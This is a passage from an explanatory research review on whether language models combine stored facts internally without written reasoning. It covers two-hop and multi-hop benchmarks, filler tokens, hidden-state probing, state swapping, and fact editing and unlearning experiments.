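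Sampling until a model answers without reasoning can also make its immediate answers look better than they are, if the model skips reasoning mainly when it is confident. On one question, Gemini always reasoned at the lowest temperature setting. Greenblatt raised the temperature and discarded replies that included reasoning, and the model then got eight out of eight right.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 presents the same difficulty as Gemini. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* quotes user guidance that "Thinking is always on", and a setting controls only how much the model thinks. OpenAI's service reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, so researchers can check whether it used none, although they have to trust the company's count.

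### The gap in 2024

GPT-4o had a composability of 92.8% on SOCRATES with written reasoning and 7.6% without it. Yang and colleagues found almost no questions that GPT-4o answered correctly when it responded immediately but missed when it wrote out its steps.

The difference between questions with a country as the bridge and those with a year was also much smaller with written reasoning than in immediate answers. Across the 41 models studied, larger models did much better than smaller ones with written reasoning but only slightly better without it. On questions whose facts both models knew, GPT-4o scored just 6.7 points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini when answering immediately.

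Yang and colleagues concluded that adding parameters alone would do little to improve latent composition. That was reasonable given the models available in 2024, but several later models have done far better on other sets of two-hop questions.

### Questions chained through numbers

A program builds Greenblatt's questions, such as the one about Tesla's age at death, by combining templates:

- The starting number may be an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, the number of seats a US state has in a legislature, or the answer to a trivia question.
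- The next lookup uses that number to find an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in a given year.
- Longer chains continue from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the prize-winner to a year or day of birth. A number found this way can start another lookup.

For the awards, the program adds 1900 to the number to get a year, so the model also has to do an addition that doesn't count as a hop. No question uses the same template twice, which prevents chains from leading back to their starting point.

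The table shows the main results without written reasoning. "Filler" means that the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The GPT-4 figures are for whichever prompt format worked best.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
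| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4's three-hop score was under 5%, so guessing could account for that too. Progress between versions was uneven, with Opus 4 doing better than the newer Opus 4.5.

These raw scores differ from composability because they include questions whose facts the model may not know. The difference is small for Opus 4.5, which recalled nearly all the single facts in a separate check and got 96.8% of the questions right when it could reason first. Its low immediate scores must therefore come almost entirely from failing to combine facts. Greenblatt reports no such check for Gemini 3 Pro. If it lacked some of the facts, its rate of combining the facts it did know would be somewhat higher than 60%, provided few of its right answers were guesses.

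The drop from two hops to three is about what independent errors would produce. A two-hop question has one join between lookups and a three-hop question has two, so a model that made each join correctly 60% of the time would get 0.6² = 36% of three-hop questions right, close to Gemini's 34%. At that rate, it would get 0.6³, or about 22%, of four-hop questions right, but Gemini scored close to chance. This suggests a limit on how many lookups Gemini can do in one pass through its layers, although the four-hop questions also use different combinations of facts, which may be harder to join.

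### Lookup tables and sums

An immediate answer can fail because the model can't take several steps in a row or because it can't recall facts partway through. To tell these causes apart, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible input and its result. The model could then answer by matching text instead of recalling facts.

When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. When it had to recall the facts, it scored below Opus 4's 31% even on two-hop questions. It can evidently follow a chain internally when the facts are in the prompt, so its main difficulty is using a result it has only worked out internally to recall the next fact.

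Another test asked models to recall several numbers and add them. None of these lookups depends on another, so a model can do them all at once. Models did better at this than at chains with the same number of facts, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. Wrong totals were often close. With six numbers to add and a median total of 288, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time. Small errors matter more in a chain, because a bridge number that is off by one leads to a different element or prize-winner.

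The clearest comparison uses two recalled numbers and adds one more lookup. The table shows results for Opus 4.5 with the question repeated and Gemini 3 Pro with filler.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element whose atomic number is the total | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Both models can name an element from its atomic number, so if a model could use the total as easily as a number in the prompt, its performance would have dropped very little. The second task leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts, but this can't explain the drop, because sums with and without them were about equally hard. Opus 4.5 could usually work out and output the total, but it could rarely use the total to look something up. This fits the explanation from the experiments on invented facts that an intermediate result may appear too late in the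 layers, or in the wrong form, for a second lookup.

The results also contradicted Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. He set two questions to test this by 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered the easier one, a sum of two recalled numbers, correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one required converting a sum into the name of an element. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly. One of the numbers in that sum is small and very familiar, so Gemini's 36% accuracy on similar questions is a better guide to its ability.

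### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens carry no information about the answer, but a model processes each of them through all its layers, which gives it more places to hold and combine results before it has to answer. Greenblatt still counts these answers as immediate because the filler adds no layers and the text never states the bridge. Repeating the question has a similar effect. Because a model reads from left to right, the second copy may also help by letting it read the opening words after it has seen the whole question.

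*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler did not help two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on standard question-answering and math tests, but warns against assuming the same of larger models. Greenblatt's earlier post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) reports that counting raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition math from 45% to 51%. Filler helped more on questions that chain facts together, nearly doubling Opus 4's two-hop score and Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score.

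One objection is that filler might act as a cue by making the prompt look like a test that calls for an exact answer. Opus 4.5 still scored 50.4% on the math problems after Greenblatt deleted the text explaining the filler. That explanation was not responsible for the filler's effect, though the filler numbers could still act as a cue.

Prompt format affects scores in some cases. Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of the two-number sums right when the prompt had no solved examples or repeats. Five repeats raised this to 84.7%, close to its score with both examples and repeats. Greenblatt could not explain why repeats can substitute for examples. A low score on immediate answers may therefore be partly due to the prompt, and comparing models with only one format could be misleading.

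### What models compute during the filler

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see whether the models use filler for calculation. They first measured the gains from filler on four tasks.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a recalled number to a given one | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that the question only describes | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
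| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Only the letter task resembles a multi-hop question about stored facts. For example, the model might have to give the last letter of a state's capital. The capital is the bridge, but the second step is spelling it rather than recalling another fact about the world. The largest gains came on the equations, which don't require the model to recall any facts.

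Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler before the question did not help, which suggests that a longer prompt alone is not enough. This would make sense if models use the filler to work on a question they have already read. However, a Qwen 3 model of similar size improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

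The researchers then translated the models' internal states at each filler token into the words or numbers they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. In correct answers, the total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In wrong answers, both numbers still appeared but the total did not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, which a wrong answer alone could not have shown.

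To check that the model used these states, Brauer and colleagues copied them between questions that had the same given number but different recalled numbers. The answer to the question the states were copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible replies, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The states clearly influence the answer, but the low rate of complete swaps suggests that much of the relevant information is elsewhere.

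Filler seems to give a model more room for its usual single pass through the layers, rather than working as a hidden chain of thought. On the equations, intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with filler as without it, but were spread over more tokens. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Extra room within a single pass would explain why filler helps Gemini 3 Pro with three hops but doesn't keep it from failing at four.

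Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler in 71% of attempts after seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words. On those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. A reply with no visible reasoning may therefore still contain tokens that the model uses to work out its answer.

### The models of late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to manage longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani ran the same 24 prompts on Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and told both to give the answer as their first token. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, and far better on the four chains that lead to a chemical element. Sol answered the shortest of these correctly 30% of the time and the others at most 4% of the time.

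Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol's is two or three. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples per model, and Astra's failures on the hardest prompts also suggest that it wasn't writing out hidden steps. The estimate is informal. Sampling a prompt 20 or 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that prompt, but 24 prompts are too few to show how it would do on others. Subramani also doesn't report testing the single facts separately, so missing knowledge may explain some of Sol's failures.

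A larger test produced similar results but is less informative about stored facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup task correctly without written reasoning, including chains of ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. If the task supplies its facts, as its name suggests, the result is comparable to Greenblatt's lookup tables rather than to the questions that require recall. Because Astra's score was perfect, the task also can't show where Astra's limit lies. Filler did still help Astra on competition math, where 500 counting tokens raised its score by about 12 points, from 77%.

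OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports time horizons that the UK AI Security Institute measured on competition math. A model's time horizon is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Math problems also require different skills from chains of facts. Astra often misses multi-hop questions that Subramani thinks people who know the facts could answer in under two minutes.

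It is uncertain why Astra improved. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, the design that let Zhang and colleagues' small models combine facts they had never seen together. Subramani suspects that looping helps by giving a model several chances to recall facts stored in its early layers. According to Subramani, OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence. Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether looping is responsible. That would require comparing two models with the same training data and a similar amount of computation, only one of them looped.

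We found no multi-hop scores for the latest Claude and Gemini models, and no score for Astra on Greenblatt's questions. It is therefore unclear whether other developers' models have improved as much, or whether Astra would still fall to chance on the four-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro failed.

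## Evidence beyond accuracy: hidden states and changed facts

Even with well-chosen questions, a correct answer about where Mara Lind's sister was born does not show whether the model identified the sister as Ilse Lind or used a shortcut. To find out, researchers can look for signs of Ilse in the model's internal activity, or change a fact about her and see which answers change with it.

### Reading the bridge from a hidden state

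As a transformer processes a question, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list at every layer. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers can apply the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang and colleagues used it to look for bridge entities in three Llama 2 models:

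1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".
2. They took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", the words that describe the bridge.
3. They converted it into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers.
4. They recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

In symbols, the score at layer l is

recall = log softmax(W · norm(x))[first token of the bridge's name],

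where x is the hidden state at that layer, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into token scores.

A famous name might score fairly high in any prompt about music, so the researchers compared the original prompt with altered versions. They replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", which Stevie Wonder did not sing, or replaced "the singer" with "a plagiarist". They counted how often Stevie Wonder scored higher with the original prompt than with the altered one. If the model were not identifying the singer, this would happen about half the time.

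For the second hop, they adjusted the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increased Stevie Wonder's score, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again 50%. This test works even when the model is wrong about the mother, because it compares the model's predictions with each other instead of with the correct answer.

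The table shows the results for the best layer, over 45,595 prompts.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence is stronger for the first hop than for the second, and only the first-hop evidence grows with model size. This fits the SOCRATES finding that larger models were only slightly better at immediate answers. Both tests succeeded on the same prompt up to 46% of the time for the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But both would succeed about 45% of the time (0.71 × 0.64) even if their results were independent, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones.

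Results varied widely by question type. The largest model passed both tests in more than 64% of prompts for up to 12 of the 52 types. One of the strongest types is about who leads the country with a given national anthem. Its bridge is a country, and country bridges also gave the highest scores in SOCRATES.

Yang and colleagues regard their results as a possible lower bound because they looked for only one route, one layer at a time, and a model may have others. The models they tested date from 2023, so the weak second hop may not hold in current models.

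### Resolved too late

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a tool that gets the model to describe one of its own hidden states in words. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they copied the state at the word "Imagine". They then gave the model a second prompt listing Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ending with "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the copied one and let the model continue. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as present in the copied state.

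The next table shows how often this worked and the average layer at which the bridge first became readable. In the cases marked wrong, the model had stored both facts but answered the combined question incorrectly.

| Model | Readable, right answers | Readable, wrong answers | First layer, right answers | First layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
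| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

When the models answered correctly, the answer was readable at the last word of the prompt in 71 to 86% of cases. It usually appeared well after the bridge, around layers 14 to 17 in the five smaller models and layer 31 in the largest. The researchers also blocked the last word from drawing on the state at "Imagine" for seven layers at a time. With this and two other checks, they found signs that relevant information passed between the two positions in 71 to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

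This suggests that early layers identify Lennon, middle layers carry the result to the end of the prompt, and later layers retrieve Yoko Ono. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. Experiments on small models trained on artificial worlds also suggest this mismatch between layers.

To test this, Biran and colleagues recorded a state from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same word in an earlier layer. This "back-patching" lets the model use its early layers again. It corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word.

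Those figures are generous, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. No single pair would correct as many. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as a way to study models, not a practical way to improve their answers. In cases the models got wrong, the bridge appeared later for four of the six models, by between 0.2 and 3 layers, but slightly earlier for the other two. This makes the timing weaker evidence than back-patching that some failures occur because the model runs out of suitable layers.

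### Longer chains and the order of hops

If a model works through the hops in layer order, the answer to a four-hop question should appear in a later layer than all three bridges. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that it often doesn't. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. They kept only the MQuAKE questions for which the model got both the combined question and each individual fact right.

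The table compares the average layer at which the first bridge became readable at the head entity with the layer at which the answer became readable at the end of the question.

| Hops | Llama 3 8B, first bridge | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J, first bridge | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

With two hops, the order matches the one Biran and colleagues described. With four, Llama's answer was readable before the first bridge, which a strict sequence of lookups can't explain. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. GPT-J's averages don't show it in this comparison, although its four-hop figures come from only 42 questions. When the comparison covered only the end of the question, the answer appeared before the first bridge in both models.

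Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later layers select among them. For example, a question that asks for a continent has only a few possible answers, so a model may have the right one partly active before it completes the chain. On this account, the sequence seen in two-hop questions is the most likely pattern, not a fixed procedure.

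They then tested whether early signs of an answer affect the model's final answer. They added noise to the head entity, copied one of the disturbed states into a normal run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing early states at the end of the question lowered this probability more than disturbing those at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, disturbing the early states at the end lowered it much less than disturbing those at the head entity.

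The clearest inversion is in Llama, while the evidence that early answers matter comes mainly from GPT-J. The results are good evidence against a strict order of hops in every question, but weaker evidence for the proposed alternative. States from early layers can also produce noisy descriptions that mention the right entity by chance. Liu and colleagues filtered the output to reduce this problem, and Llama's four-hop inversion remained.

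An example from a much larger model does follow the expected order. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates, from an average over 1,000 prompts, which words a hidden state makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Although the task is arithmetic rather than a chain of stored facts, it has an intermediate value that the model never wrote.

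The order that researchers see may depend on the tool they use. The same paper reports that the tuned lens, which researchers train to match a model's final predictions, tends to show the answer and miss the intermediate steps.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, asked more broadly whether tasks that mostly need recall look different inside a model from tasks that mostly need reasoning. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct multiple-choice option from a model's hidden state before it answered. On two science and medical benchmarks, the classifiers became more accurate through the middle and later layers. On a logic benchmark and a math benchmark, the classifiers for two of the three models barely beat always guessing the most common option, and those for the third did only somewhat better.

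The study doesn't settle the dispute over hop order, since its classifiers tested for the final option and not for bridge entities. The researchers also didn't change any internal states to test cause. One of their checks is still a useful warning, because it showed that much of the apparent difference between tasks depended on how each prompt ended. The number of early-layer values close to zero differed across 24 benchmarks, but adding the same word, "Answer:", to the end of every prompt reduced these differences and largely reshuffled the order of the benchmarks.

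### What a readable bridge does not prove

In Llama 3 8B, the bridge could be read from the hidden states equally often whether the model got the question right or wrong. Finding John Lennon in a hidden state therefore does not show that the model used him to find Yoko Ono. It may have linked "Imagine" directly with Ono while also representing Lennon, because the song is associated with both people.

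Patchscopes may also add information that the original hidden state lacked, because it inserts the state into a new prompt and the model keeps processing it. If the state contains only "the performer of Imagine", the remaining layers might identify Lennon during the test. Biran and colleagues argue that if the model can extract the name during the test, it can probably do so while answering the question too. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model actually does so.

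Conversely, a model can use information that a tool does not show. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude continued a passage in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about the time of the events. The lens also identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss a bridge entity with a long or rare name.

Swapping states is a stronger test. Suppose Jon Hale's sister is Clara Venn, who was born in Osk. A researcher could copy the state that seems to represent Clara from a run on a question about Jon's sister, then replace Ilse's state with it while the model answers the question about Mara's sister. If the answer changes from Dree to Osk, the copied state clearly affects the answer.

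Even then, the copied state may contain more than the bridge. If the first question also asked for a birthplace, the state might already include "Osk", and the swap would transfer the answer itself. Copying Clara's state from a question about something else, such as her job, would be better because the model would then have to look up her birthplace after the swap.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on their small models trained on an artificial world. They replaced the bridge's state at the fifth layer with the same entity's state from a different fact. If the two states are interchangeable, the model should still find the answer. They compared how often the replacement worked with the model's accuracy at different points in training, and concluded that two-hop ability develops as an entity's states become more alike across contexts. In the invented world, the model would represent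 Ilse in much the same way whether she appears as Mara's sister or as the leader of Corvane's delegation.

Anthropic's researchers swapped concepts in a full-size model, Claude. When they told it to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the reply. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", Claude named rugby instead. They then split the internal representation of various concepts into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation, but swapping it moved the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

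This experiment tests what Claude reports, not how it combines facts. But most of the information about a concept had little effect on the answer, so researchers need to test separately whether information is present and whether it affects the answer. Anthropic also reports that once "France" is active in the readable part, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A bridge entity needs this flexibility because it has to work with many different second facts.

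### Changing one fact

If a model composes its answers, changing Ilse Lind's birthplace in the model from Dree to Osk should also change its answer about Mara's sister. The table shows how to interpret each possible result.

| Ilse's birthplace | Birthplace of Mara's sister | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Osk | Osk | The model combined the new fact with the old one |
| Osk | Dree | It had stored the combined answer, or the edit did not reach the second lookup |
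| Dree | Dree | The edit failed |

The first explanation also requires that unrelated answers stay the same. If the model now gives "Osk" as Piet Oren's birthplace too, it may have learned to give that answer to any question about a birthplace.

Zhong and colleagues designed MQuAKE to test this at scale. Each item pairs a chain of two to four real facts with a multi-hop question about the end of the chain. The researchers edit one or more of the facts, which changes the correct answer. One part of the benchmark uses real changes, such as a new prime minister. The other, MQuAKE-CF, uses counterfactual edits, which replace true facts with false ones.

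One question asks for the city where the employer of the film *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The original chain goes from *WALL-E* to Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. To reach the new answer, Beijing, the model has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that Watt's employer is the University of Glasgow.

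After its parameters were edited with MEMIT, a method that changes selected parameters directly, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts. But its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 40.5% to 7.0%. Failed edits explain little of this drop. Even if every question depended on four edits, the model would recall all four about 86% of the time (0.962⁴), so its accuracy would be near 35% if it combined the facts as often as before.

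GPT-J may never have combined the original facts, and may instead have stored many of the old answers whole. It may also have combined them, with MEMIT changing only the place or form in which the model looks up a fact for a direct question. The result is consistent with both explanations. Shi's modified training method roughly doubled two-hop accuracy on newly taught facts, which is evidence that the way an edit stores a fact accounts for at least part of the problem.

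*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a more informative design, which divides MQuAKE questions for GPT-J into 240 where the edited fact comes first and 359 where it comes second. For each question, it also tests the edited fact in new wording and the unedited fact on its own. If edits fail because the second lookup happens in layers they did not reach, edits to the second fact should carry over to the multi-hop answer less often than edits to the first.

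### The objection to false facts

Zheng and colleagues object that counterfactual edits contradict other facts a model has learned. For example, one edit in MQuAKE-CF moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. The question of which countries are most likely to win the 2028 European Football Championship then has no clear answer, because the model still has many stored facts about British teams in European football. A model that keeps giving the old answer may be combining facts correctly, but using the many facts that the researchers left unchanged.

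To estimate how common the problem is, Zheng and colleagues counted Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of an edited fact and its original object, such as "UK" and "Europe". In MQuAKE-CF, 38% of these pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles. The figure is 10% for CounterFact, another editing benchmark, and 0.4% for ParallelEvents, their own collection of fictional future events. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on false versions of the frequently mentioned facts, it correctly answered only 18% of questions about related facts.

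The counts show that many of the original facts appear frequently in ordinary text, but they don't measure how many other facts each edit contradicts. The 18% is also hard to interpret without a score for rarely mentioned pairs, because fine-tuned facts often fail to generalize even when they contradict nothing.

Another of their experiments suggests that contradictions don't always prevent a model from using an edit. Using their own training method, which includes written reasoning, they taught the same Llama model 100 false facts from *MQuAKE-Remastered*, a later version of the benchmark by Zhong, Lu and colleagues.

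| Training data | Questions used in training | New questions affected by the edits | Questions that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts only | 73% | 76% | 10% |
| Unchanged facts only | 1% | 3% | 59% |
| Both | 85% | 77% | 52% |

The edits carried over well to new questions, but training on them alone ruined the answers that should have stayed the same. On the affected questions, the first and third rows are almost the same. High accuracy after an edit is therefore good evidence of consistency only if the model is also tested on questions whose answers the edit should not change.

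Fictional future events avoid most contradictions, but they give a model no old answer to replace, so they can't show whether it had stored one as a single fact. Real changes, like a new prime minister, do replace an old answer without contradicting other facts, but newer models soon learn them from ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues point out that the real changes in MQuAKE date from 2021 to 2023.

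### Removing a fact

A related test is to make a model unlearn a fact. If the model needs that fact to answer a multi-hop question, it should then get the question wrong. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact, which suggests that those answers had another source.

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models, using direct questions and the six logical structures described earlier. They measured forgetting as

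1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

A score of 100% means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and a negative score means it improved. The table gives the average and range over the 18 combinations of method and model, calculated from their results.

| Type of question | Average forgetting | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44% | 6% | 80% |
| Chain | 43% | −16% | 83% |
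| Rule applied to a case | 36% | −55% | 77% |
| Alias substitution | 47% | 18% | 82% |
| Intersection | 53% | 11% | 88% |
| Elimination | 39% | 5% | 81% |
| Backward inference | 34% | −44% | 89% |

On average, models lost about as much accuracy on chains as on direct questions, which is what we would expect if they answer chains by combining the same facts. But the losses varied widely by method and question type. With one method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 59% of its accuracy on direct questions and 64% on chains, but only 28% on backward inference. With another, it lost 21% on direct questions and 79% on elimination.

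Qian and colleagues conclude that testing only direct questions and chains can make unlearning look more complete than it is. This is a fair warning, but the remaining accuracy isn't always evidence that the model still has the removed fact. A model can answer many elimination and backward-inference questions from information in the prompt, without that fact. That may also be why some backward-inference scores rose after unlearning.

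A large drop also doesn't prove that an answer depended on the missing fact, because some methods damage the model more generally. One of them halved Llama's score on a separate reasoning test, and a model that impaired would miss many multi-hop questions even if it still had every fact. To separate these effects, a researcher could compare chains that use the removed fact with similar chains that don't. If the model had been combining facts, its accuracy should fall sharply only on the first group.
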